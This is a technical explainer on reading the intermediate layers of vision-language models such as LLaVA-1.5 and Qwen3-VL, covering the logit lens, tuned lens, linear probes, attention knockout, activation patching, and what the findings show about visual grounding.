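# Reading the intermediate layers of vision-language models, and what they show about grounding

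## How a vision-language model processes an image, and how its layers are read

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. A user supplies a picture and a question, and the model outputs text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Papers also call these models LVLMs, MLLMs or multimodal LLMs. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025), the most common design connects a vision encoder to a large language model through a small bridge module.

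A vision-language model has dozens of layers between the image and the answer, and each layer produces one vector for every position in the input. Anyone with the model's weights can copy out the vectors from any layer. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLM-Lens, a toolkit for doing this that covers 16 base models. Many researchers and engineers prefer the vectors of a middle layer to the final output because they think the last layers specialise in choosing the next word. Whether an experiment supports that view depends on which position and layer the vectors came from and which tool was used to read them.

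### One photograph and one question

LLaVA-1.5 is often used in these experiments because it is open and has an unusually simple design. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) give it a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle in a city street. They ask, "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?", and instruct it to reply in a single word or phrase. The model outputs "Yellow".

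The photograph first goes to the vision encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and outputs one vector per patch, 576 in all, as *Imp* (2024) describes. Each vector can include information from every other patch, so the vector for a patch of shirt may already contain information about the street.

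These vectors do not yet have the format of the language model's word vectors. A connector converts them. The first LLaVA model, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a single matrix:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the resulting sequence of visual tokens, each with as many entries as a word vector. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. Leaving out constant terms, the connector computes $H_v = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 Z_v)$, where GELU is the nonlinear function between the two layers.

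Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. First they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on about 595,000 images with captions. Then they trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. In both stages they computed the error only on the answer tokens, so this training shapes the vector at an image position only through its effect on the answer, and never trains it to predict a word. This matters for one of the reading tools described later.

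The model splits the question into tokens and looks up a stored vector for each one. It then joins everything into one sequence, usually a fixed system message followed by the 576 visual tokens and then the question. From here on, the language model treats visual and text tokens alike. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the language model is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers, while the CLIP encoder has 24 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Layer positions such as "layer 16 of 32" or "50% depth" will always refer to the language model.

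Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write out the computation. Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, which researchers call a hidden state. Each layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Information about the shirt can therefore only reach the position where the model produces its answer through attention.

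An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a table of weights, in which row $s$ gives the proportions in which position $s$ draws on the others:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d/H}} + M\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ are projections of the hidden states, $d$ is the length of a hidden state, $H$ is the number of heads, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. $M$ is the causal mask:

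$$M_{s,t} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } t > s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so no position can draw on a later one.

After the last layer, $L$, the model takes the hidden state at the last position, $N$, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $E$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$P_N = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{L})$$

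The result is a probability for every token. In the example "Yellow" comes out on top. For a longer answer the model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. (The formula omits a normalisation step just before $E$.)

The model produces a hidden state at every layer and position. The positions fall into three groups. The *image positions* hold the 576 patches, and the *question positions* hold the words of the question. The *last position* is the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Reading layer 16 at the shirt's patches is a different experiment from reading it at the last position, though reports may describe both as reading "the middle layer".

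### What the mask keeps out of the image positions

When the image comes before the question, the causal mask keeps the states at the image positions from depending on the question at any layer. At layer 1, an image position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, none of which contains any part of the question. The same is true at layer 2, whose inputs are the outputs of layer 1, and at every later layer.

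In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked this in two current models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They kept the image, replaced the prompt with another of the same length and recorded the largest change in the image-position states, which was exactly 0.0 at every layer. When they put the prompt before the image, the change reached 155.7. *From Vision to Language* (2026) points out that experiments that block the flow from text to image therefore make no sense in the usual order, image first, because there is no such attention to block.

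The states at the image positions depend on any text before the image, including the system message. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared patch states in Qwen3-VL with those for the same image shown alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and they attribute the difference from 1 to the system message. When the question came before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the patches that changed most. Patches also decoded to words closer to the question when it came first.

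So when the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the model can combine the two only from the question onwards. The position of the word "shirt" can draw on the whole image and on the question up to that word, and the last position can draw on everything. If a tool reads "yellow" from the shirt's patches, the model computed that from the image without using the question, so the reading doesn't show how the model chose its answer. This applies only to the language model. In InstructBLIP, an older system, the connector also uses the instruction, so the question can affect the visual tokens before they enter the sequence.

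### Reading a state with the model's own vocabulary

The simplest reading tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the final step of the model and applies it early:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_i^{\ell}) = E\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{\ell})$$

Norm is the model's own final normalisation, and a softmax over the resulting scores gives a probability for every token. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what the shortcut amounts to. Because layers only add to the hidden state, the final state equals the intermediate one plus the sum of all later updates:

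$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a_i^{k} + f_i^{k}\right)$$

The logit lens treats the later layers as if they added nothing. Applied to the last position at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, it shows which word the model would favour if its output were computed directly from that layer.

The lens needs no training or labelled data, and anything it finds is already in a form that the output step can use. But Belrose and colleagues found that it failed to produce plausible predictions on several text models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word was often the input token itself. Even where the output looked sensible, it was biased towards certain words, by around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068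 bits. A middle layer may store information in directions that the unembedding matrix does not pick up, so a blank or nonsensical reading is weak evidence that the information is missing.

At image positions there is a further difficulty. At the last position the lens at least asks for something that the model will go on to produce, namely the next word. A patch has no next word to predict, and the visual training never graded one. If the lens nevertheless returns "shirt" at a patch of shirt, that is a finding about how the model represents images, and it was not guaranteed in advance. (Other methods compare a patch with the hidden states of words in real sentences instead of with the rows of $E$.)

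The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a repair, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h + b_{\ell})$$

The matrix $A_{\ell}$ and the vector $b_{\ell}$ translate from the format of layer $\ell$ to the format of the last layer. Training adjusts them to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training does not change the model or use correct answers. The resulting predictions were markedly better and much less biased than the logit lens's.

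This choice of target also limits what the tuned lens can show. The lens measures how much of the final output is already present at layer $\ell$. If a middle layer holds the right colour but the final output is wrong, the lens has been trained to reproduce the wrong output. It is therefore poorly suited to testing the claim that middle layers contain more information about the image than the answer reveals.

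### Training a probe to predict a property

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some chosen property from hidden states. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the linear form:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h^{\ell} + b)$$

To probe for colour, a researcher collects many images with known colours, runs them through the frozen model, saves the states at one layer and one kind of position, and trains $W$ and $b$ on some of those states. The probe is then tested on the rest. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without affecting what they measure.

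In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The error fell because information about the image became easier for a linear classifier to use, not because the deeper layers contain more of it. Each layer computes its output from the previous one alone, and by the data processing inequality, such a step never adds information about the original input. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph would help somebody standing near the lion.

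In a vision-language model, this argument applies to all the positions of a layer together, but a single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. For example, a probe at the word "shirt" may find nothing about colour at layer 2 and a great deal at layer 15, because attention has moved that information there in the layers between.

High accuracy has another possible explanation, which is that the probe learned the task from its training examples and owes little to the structure of the states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their real task was to label words with parts of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it fixed, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. They then defined

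$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes look equally good if judged only by accuracy on the real task. Using selectivity instead can also reverse a comparison between layers. The first layer of the language model had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Any ranking of layers by probe accuracy has the same problem.

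*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to doubt control tasks. It tested a different kind of probe, which scored well on a random control task and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states can help a probe predict random labels if they record which word they represent, because each label depends only on the word, but control tasks assume that they cannot help. Selectivity is still the standard check in the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and reporting it seems better than omitting it.

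Even a selective probe may mislead about what the model does. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built groups of four cases by crossing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act. Only acting in the hazardous scene was unsafe, so neither the image nor the text alone could pick out the unsafe case in more than half of the groups. A linear probe at the last position of Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of the groups. But a probe also reached 93.0% when the researchers encoded image and text separately and placed the two vectors side by side, so the high score doesn't show that the model had combined scene and request. A linear probe can add a score for "hazardous" to a score for "acting", which gives the unsafe case the highest total without any interaction inside the model.

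### Changing a run to test what the answer depends on

The lenses and the probe do not alter the model's computation, so they cannot show that the model uses the information they detect. To test this, researchers intervene in the computation and check whether the answer changes.

Attention knockout comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They wanted to know how a text model completes a phrase such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their method adds entries to the causal mask. To stop position $s$ from drawing on an earlier position $t$ at layer $\ell$, they set

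$$M_{s,t}^{\ell,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

and leave the rest of the model alone. The remaining attention weights in that row grow so that they again sum to one. Geva and colleagues blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured the relative change in the probability $p$ of the original answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{intact}}}{p_{\text{intact}}}$$

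Blocking the last position from the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60%. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues applied the method to images, where one can separately block the question positions from the image, the last position from the image, or the last position from the question.

A knockout cuts only direct connections. Abhinandan and colleagues stopped the last position of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image at all 36 layers, with the question in its usual place after the image. Accuracy on 250 yes/no pairs did not change, whereas blocking attention to the question instead lowered it by 5.6 percentage points. The image could still have influenced the answers, because the question positions could attend to it and pass information to the last position. Testing whether the model needs the image would require blocking this indirect route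 too.

Activation patching replaces the states themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure, which carries over easily to the shirt. One prepares two inputs that differ in a single respect, say the original photograph and a copy in which the shirt is blue. One runs the model on the original and saves its hidden states. Then one runs it on the copy, but at a chosen layer and position overwrites the state with the saved one:

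$$h_i^{\ell}(\text{blue}) \leftarrow h_i^{\ell}(\text{yellow})$$

All later layers compute as usual from the altered state. If the answer moves from "Blue" towards "Yellow", the transplanted state carried the colour in a form that the model uses. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the colour information affects the answer.

The direction of the transplant affects the conclusion. Copying a state from the original run into the altered one (denoising) tests whether that state is *sufficient* to restore the original answer. Copying the other way (noising) tests whether the state is *necessary* for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example that the two tests can disagree. If the answer requires both of two components, restoring one does nothing, while damaging either one breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one works, and damaging one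 has no effect. Real models contain such backups, which partly compensate when the main component fails, so a null result from noising alone is not strong evidence that a component is unimportant.

Patching also reveals only the components that process the difference between the two inputs. If the inputs differ only in the shirt's colour, for example, patching doesn't show how the model located the shirt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in text models, the choice of altered input and of the quantity measured can also change the findings.

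### Three meanings of "grounding"

Papers on vision-language models often conclude that a model's states or answers are "grounded", meaning that they depend on the image. The word covers at least three different claims.

One claim is that the hidden states *encode the image*. The evidence comes from applying a logit lens or a probe to the relevant patches. In Qwen3-VL, for example, Abhinandan and colleagues decoded the layer 28 hidden states (of 36 layers, 78% depth) at the patches showing a cat and obtained words such as "asleep" and "striped".

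Another is that the *answer follows the image*, so a different picture leads to a different answer where it should. Liu and colleagues mean this when they say that extra visual training data improved the "visual groundness" of LLaVA-1.5's responses. A correct answer may instead come from a language prior, the answer a model favours from its text training whatever the image shows, such as yellow for a banana. In an extreme failure, Abhinandan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to every question in POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, when it received the question before the image. It therefore scored 50%, compared with 87.1% when the question came after the image.

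The remaining claim is that *words are tied to image regions*. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes 86,000 examples in which the model must give the coordinates of a box around the part of the image that matches a description. A model that returns the right box for "the man's shirt" is grounded in this sense.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. When the question came first, the patches in Qwen3-VL still decoded to sensible words, and more of them related to the question, yet the model gave more wrong answers. Asked about the man's shirt in the ironing photograph, LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yellow", and in the same conversation it describes the vehicle under him as a yellow SUV. The shirt answer may well follow the image, but it would have been just as correct if the model had taken the colour from the car.

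## Why a middle layer may be easier to read than the last one

The usual argument for reading a middle layer is that training a model to predict the next token should make its last layers specialise in that task. Some steps of this argument follow from the architecture, while others are guesses about what training tends to produce.

### The last layer at the last position

*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) writes the standard training loss for an answer of $T$ tokens as

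$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i \mid X, x_{<i})$$

Here $X$ is the system message, the image and the question, and $x_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. The model computes each probability from one last-layer state, which it uses for nothing else. Other positions cannot attend to that state, because attention in layer $L$ uses the states of layer $L-1$ and there is no layer $L+1$. A state at layer 20, by contrast, can also help predict words much later in the answer, because later positions can attend to it.

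For the ironing photograph, the last layer at the last position has to score "Yellow" above every other token. The loss doesn't require that same state to represent the vehicle or the street, or to remove them. A state with thousands of entries can rank "Yellow" first and still carry much other information, so specialisation is plausible but not proven.

### The last layer at the image positions

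A stricter result holds for the patches. For one attention head in the last layer, leaving out normalisation and the output projection, the update at position $s$ is

$$a_s^{L} = \sum_{t \le s} A_{s,t}^{L}\, V h_t^{L-1}$$

where the matrix $V$ selects what each position passes on. The weights $A_{s,t}^{L}$ also come from layer $L-1$. The state that predicts an answer token therefore depends on the image through $h_t^{L-1}$. The last-layer states of the patches, $h_t^{L}$, appear neither in this sum nor in the loss, so

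$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t^{L}} = 0 \quad \text{for every image position } t$$

Skipping the last layer, layer 32, at all 576 image positions of LLaVA-1.5 would not change the answer. Reading layer 32 at the shirt's patches therefore means reading output that the model does not use.

*Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) likewise notes that the usual loss supervises only text outputs. Some newer systems change this. *DV-SFT* (2026), for example, trains image positions directly, using words that appear inside the patches as labels. *MetaMorph* (2024) adds an output head that predicts visual tokens, but it computes the loss only on the response, so an image in the prompt still has no target of its own.

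The last-layer states can still hold information despite the zero gradient, because the layer adds an update to $h_t^{L-1}$ and most of what was there carries forward unless the update cancels it. The layer also applies the same weights at every position. Those weights were trained to turn states into word predictions at text positions, and they seem to do something similar to patches. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that the model's final output at an image position was often a word relevant to that patch, although the model was never trained to predict one there. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025) ran the same kind of test and also found words that matched the patches.

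The derivation covers only the last layer. At layer 31 of 32, the patches still feed the last layer's attention, so training can shape them. The derivation therefore gives a reason to avoid the last layer at the image positions, but not to prefer layer 16 to layer 30. That preference would require evidence that the late layers hardly draw on the patches, which attention knockout can test.

### More information, or easier access

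It is tempting to say that a middle layer "keeps more" information about the image than the last one. Taken over all positions together, the data processing inequality rules this out. With $H^{\ell}$ standing for all the states after layer $\ell$, it gives

$$I(\text{input};H^{\ell+1}) \le I(\text{input};H^{\ell})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. By this measure no layer can beat layer 0, the input to the language model.

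For text, the last layer may lose no information. According to the summary in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same hidden state in a decoder-only model, even if one looks only at the last layer and the last position. That single vector therefore identifies the whole prompt in principle. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the hard part is computing the prompt from the states efficiently. The theorem gives no such guarantee for images, because LLaVA's visual tokens do not come from a finite vocabulary, but it shows that a layer can be very hard to read even when it has lost no information.

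A layer can make a property easier for a linear probe to read without adding information. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the man's shirt is yellow and $-1$ otherwise, and let $b$ record the same for the car. Suppose a state contains $a$ and $b$, and we want to know whether they are equal. A linear probe computes $w_1a + w_2b + c$ and checks the sign. No choice of weights gets more than three of the four combinations right. If a feed-forward network adds the product $ab$ to the state, a probe can read the answer from that one entry and get all four right. The product adds no information, because $a$ and $b$ already determine it. A later layer can also make a property harder to read, for instance by mixing it with large unrelated values.

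This is why layer 0 isn't automatically the best choice. At the image positions, it holds the connector's output, and a simple probe may fail to extract a property that depends on several patches. At the last position, it holds nothing about the image because attention hasn't yet brought any image information there. Except where a single position gains information through attention, "keeps more" is best understood as "is easier for a simple probe to extract", and a different probe might rank the layers differently.

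### Blue and yellow

Suppose a model sees a blue banana and must name its colour. To keep the arithmetic short, give it a vocabulary of two words and leave out normalisation. At the last position, the scores develop like this:

| Layer | Score for "blue" | Score for "yellow" | Probability of "blue" | Probability of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Last | 2.2 | 3.0 | 31% | 69% |

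At the middle layer, the probability of "blue" is $e^{2.0}/(e^{2.0}+e^{0.5}) = 0.82$, so a logit lens there would return "blue". The later layers add 2.5 to the logit for "yellow" and 0.2 to the logit for "blue", so the model answers "yellow".

The later layers put yellow ahead of blue without erasing blue, whose score actually went up. Suppose an ordinary yellow banana ends with a blue score of 0.3. The model answers "yellow" to both photographs, but a probe that checks whether the blue score exceeds 1 can still tell them apart at the last layer. To erase the colour from this score, the later layers would have to bring it to the same value for both bananas. Even then, the colour might survive in other directions of the state or at the patches.

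The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers have measured such conflicts between the image and the language prior in real models. The example doesn't show that a reading from the middle layer is generally better than one from the last. If poor light made a yellow banana look blue, the same later updates would correct the mistake.

### Evidence from text models

The best-known evidence that middle layers give better general-purpose features comes from text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used vectors from every layer of several models as embeddings, or summaries of a text's meaning. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in hidden words; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a different mechanism. The researchers scored each layer on 32 English tasks from the standard MTEB benchmark, including classifying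 messages, grouping articles by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. They put the vectors of a prompt's tokens into a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^{\top}$, divide each by their sum to get $p_i$, and take the entropy:

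$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If all the token vectors point the same way, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the entropy $S$ is zero. If they spread evenly over $n$ directions, $S$ is $\log n$. In Pythia the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, and Skean and colleagues think that the model discards noise there while keeping the important information. BERT shows little of this drop. In four of the five vision models they also tested, accuracy rose up to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, which learns to predict the next image patch, accuracy peaked in the middle. They conclude that training to predict the next element causes the pattern, whether the data are words or images.

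Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer somewhat favours the middle, because there are more layers to choose from. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also report results at a fixed depth. They trained linear probes on nine newer language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, for 24 classification tasks. Moving from the last hidden state to the one at 60% depth changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Using the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward network at the same depth improved accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points. They picked this location after seeing the results, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Still, the results suggest that depth alone matters less than it appeared to from the earlier numbers.

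In other work, the best layer is nearer the end. *ReverseEOL* (2026) measured how well vectors from three 7-billion-parameter models captured sentence similarity. The last layer was consistently worse than the best one, but the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it. This fits a narrow version of the training argument, in which only the very end of the model specialises.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) challenges the compression account. The study tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. One test checked whether a sentence lay closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence that shared its words but not its meaning. Another used linear probes to recover each token's identity. Both wording and meaning were hard to read between 40% and 60% depth, where entropy is low or just starting to rise again.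 Scores on most kinds of task dropped at mid-depth, then recovered and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. Clustering and reranking scores did not show this drop. If the paper is right, compression does not explain why a layer is useful, and the best layers are usually later than the middle.

The training objective itself is a better-supported explanation. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists earlier cases in which middle layers worked best because the model had trained on a substitute task, such as colouring grey photographs. If the objective is responsible, changing it should help the last layer, and to a large extent it does. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model on its target task, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers, whereas before fine-tuning it had peaked earlier on unfamiliar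 data. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested models trained to produce embeddings of text and images, varying the layer that supplied the vectors for individual tokens. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 80.16 with layer 20 of 28 and 80.10 with the last, and jina-embeddings-v4 did best with its last layer by more than 2.5 points. The comparison slightly favours the last layer, which always supplied an additional vector for the whole input.

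Next-token prediction is probably not the only cause. In the vision experiments of Odonnat and colleagues, choosing the best layer and component reduced errors by 15.7% in ViT, which learned from labelled images, and by 10.8% in AIMv2, a next-element predictor like AIM. The gains were smaller in models trained on more data. They were larger on unfamiliar images, which suggests that the last layer performs worse whenever the new task is far from the training data. These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, and the gains combine the effects of choosing a layer and choosing a component.

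These text results may not hold for the language model inside LLaVA. Where researchers have used Skean and colleagues' measure on vision-language models, they have looked at a different part. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to the vision encoder. In LLaVA-Video, using the last of the encoder's 27 layers gave the best answers on five of seven benchmarks. Choosing an encoder layer is separate from choosing a language-model layer, and the encoder does not predict the next word.

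### A shared space for languages and images

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers another reason to expect readable middle layers. It proposes that a model maps a Chinese sentence, its English translation and a picture of the same scene to nearby vectors in its middle layers, computes with those vectors, and uses its last layers mainly to convert the result into the required output format. If the hypothesis is right, tools made for text should also work on images in the middle layers.

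The test compares similarities. For an input $x$, a matching input $y$ of another kind and an unrelated input $u$ of the same kind as $y$, the hypothesis predicts

$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x),h(y)) > \mathrm{sim}(h(x),h(u))$$

This held most clearly in the middle layers of several language models, tested on 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs. It also held for 1,000 photographs and their captions in LLaVA-7B and in Chameleon-7B, which learned from images and text together. Wu and colleagues then gave LLaVA single-colour images and applied the logit lens to the patches. In some intermediate layers, the top word in the whole vocabulary was the right colour more than 20% of the time. This is far above chance, though most patches still decoded to something else.

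They also showed Chameleon an image with two colours and asked which colours were present. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the states at the patches of one colour with a fixed vector, the unembedding row of a new colour word minus that of the old one. With the best starting layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. So later computation in Chameleon can take a colour from a word vector placed at an image position, but this doesn't establish that the model normally stores colours that way. When Wu and colleagues used the logit lens on photographs, Chameleon's patches matched their object labels better than random labels at only one middle layer, and the difference there was not significant.

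A stronger part of the hypothesis is that the shared space is close to the model's main training language, usually English. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens ranked the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31 of 32. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) supports the broader idea of a shared space in a related Llama model. The model's representations of different languages start apart, converge towards the middle layers and separate again, although some converge more than others. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) suggests instead that large models often process each language in a separate region of the representation space, which would explain why they answer inconsistently across languages.

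How strongly a hidden state appears to represent English also depends on the tool. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared several ways of identifying a hidden state's language. The plain logit lens gave more weight to English than a method based on the state's position relative to examples of each language. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the task, but perhaps because it learns to imitate the final output. A logit lens alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the model "thinks in English". The same caution applies to English words decoded from patches, since the lens can return only what the vocabulary contains.

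Images and text may share representations outside the middle layers too. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its patches produced a similar vector at that layer. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed, with a hint about the category. For images made using layer 1 of Gemma's 34 layers, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons. Without hints, it reliably recognised only the animals. Recognition fell sharply for images made using the middle layers, where the hypothesis predicts the closest match, but this may only mean that the search over pixels failed.

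## Decoding LLaVA's image patches into words

In October 2024, two research groups independently applied the logit lens to LLaVA's patches. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, first asked where LLaVA-1.5 stores information about an object. The language model might rely on the patches that show the object, or mainly on a few background patches with unusually large vectors. Earlier work on vision encoders had found that such background patches seem to collect information about the whole image.

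### Removing an object's visual tokens

Neo and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a large collection in which people have outlined and labelled everyday objects. They chose images with fewer than four labelled objects, in which the target object appeared once and was small, covering about 13 of the 576 patches on average. They then hid the object under noise in a copy of each image, and kept the image only if LLaVA identified the object in the original but not in the copy. This ruled out objects that the model could guess from the rest of the scene, and left 4,318 images.

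They then replaced the visual tokens of selected patches with an average token computed from 50,000 other photographs. The average token is a vector of roughly normal length, so the language model still receives a plausible input. They made the replacement at layer 0, after the encoder had processed the complete image.

The researchers tested the model in three ways. They asked it to describe the image and checked whether the description named the object. They asked it whether the object was in the image. For a separate set of 100 images, they wrote open questions, such as "What is on the bed?", and started the model's answer with "It is a". The table gives the share of initially correct identifications that failed after the replacement.

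| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's patches | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and patches up to two away | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Patches with the highest attribution | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Patches with unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

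The patches with the highest attribution were identified using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributed to the answer "Yes". They are a stronger baseline than random patches, but replacing the object's patches and their neighbours still impaired the model's answers more, with fewer tokens replaced. Removing the large-vector patches had very little effect, though there were only three per image.

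The sample for these figures is probably much smaller than 4,318. Every LLaVA-1.5 percentage in the description and yes/no tests is a multiple of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests about 40 scored images. The gap between 72% and 2% is far too large to be chance even with a sample that small, but the gap between 72% and 49% is less certain. The study's second model, LLaVA-Phi, provides stronger evidence. Its yes/no percentages fit a sample of nearly 500, and replacing the object and its neighbours broke 86% of those answers, while replacing the 40 patches with the highest attribution broke 27%.

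Information about an object is therefore mostly local, but it extends beyond the object's outline. Replacing only the patches inside the outline stopped LLaVA from naming the object in a third of its descriptions, and replacing the neighbouring patches as well more than doubled that share. The encoder mixes information between patches, which would explain the difference. This mixing may also explain why 28% of the descriptions still named the object after both sets of patches were replaced. LLaVA had failed to name these objects when they were covered with noise, so the encoder had probably passed some information about them to patches further away.

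This experiment shows that the answer depends on the tokens in and around the object, but not how those tokens encode the information or what later layers do with it.

### What the patches decode to

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens at every image position and layer of LLaVA-1.5 and took the top token. In the late layers, many patches decoded to a word for what they showed. Some words were more specific than the object's name. Patches of a patterned sweater decoded to "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross", while a child's face decoded to "look" and "gaz". In one image, the words for "year" and "month" came out in Chinese and Korean. Neo and colleagues call it surprising that the lens works on image patches, since LLaVA isn't trained to predict tokens at image positions. They suggest that language models build up their states by promoting words in the vocabulary,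 and that this process carries over to patches.

They then counted how often this happens, using 170 images in which the labelled object was much larger. In the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches had the correct object name as their top token. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33 (the count appears to include the input), roughly 80% of the way through the model. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from another family, the share was 6.5%, and the best layer was on average layer 25.1 of 29.

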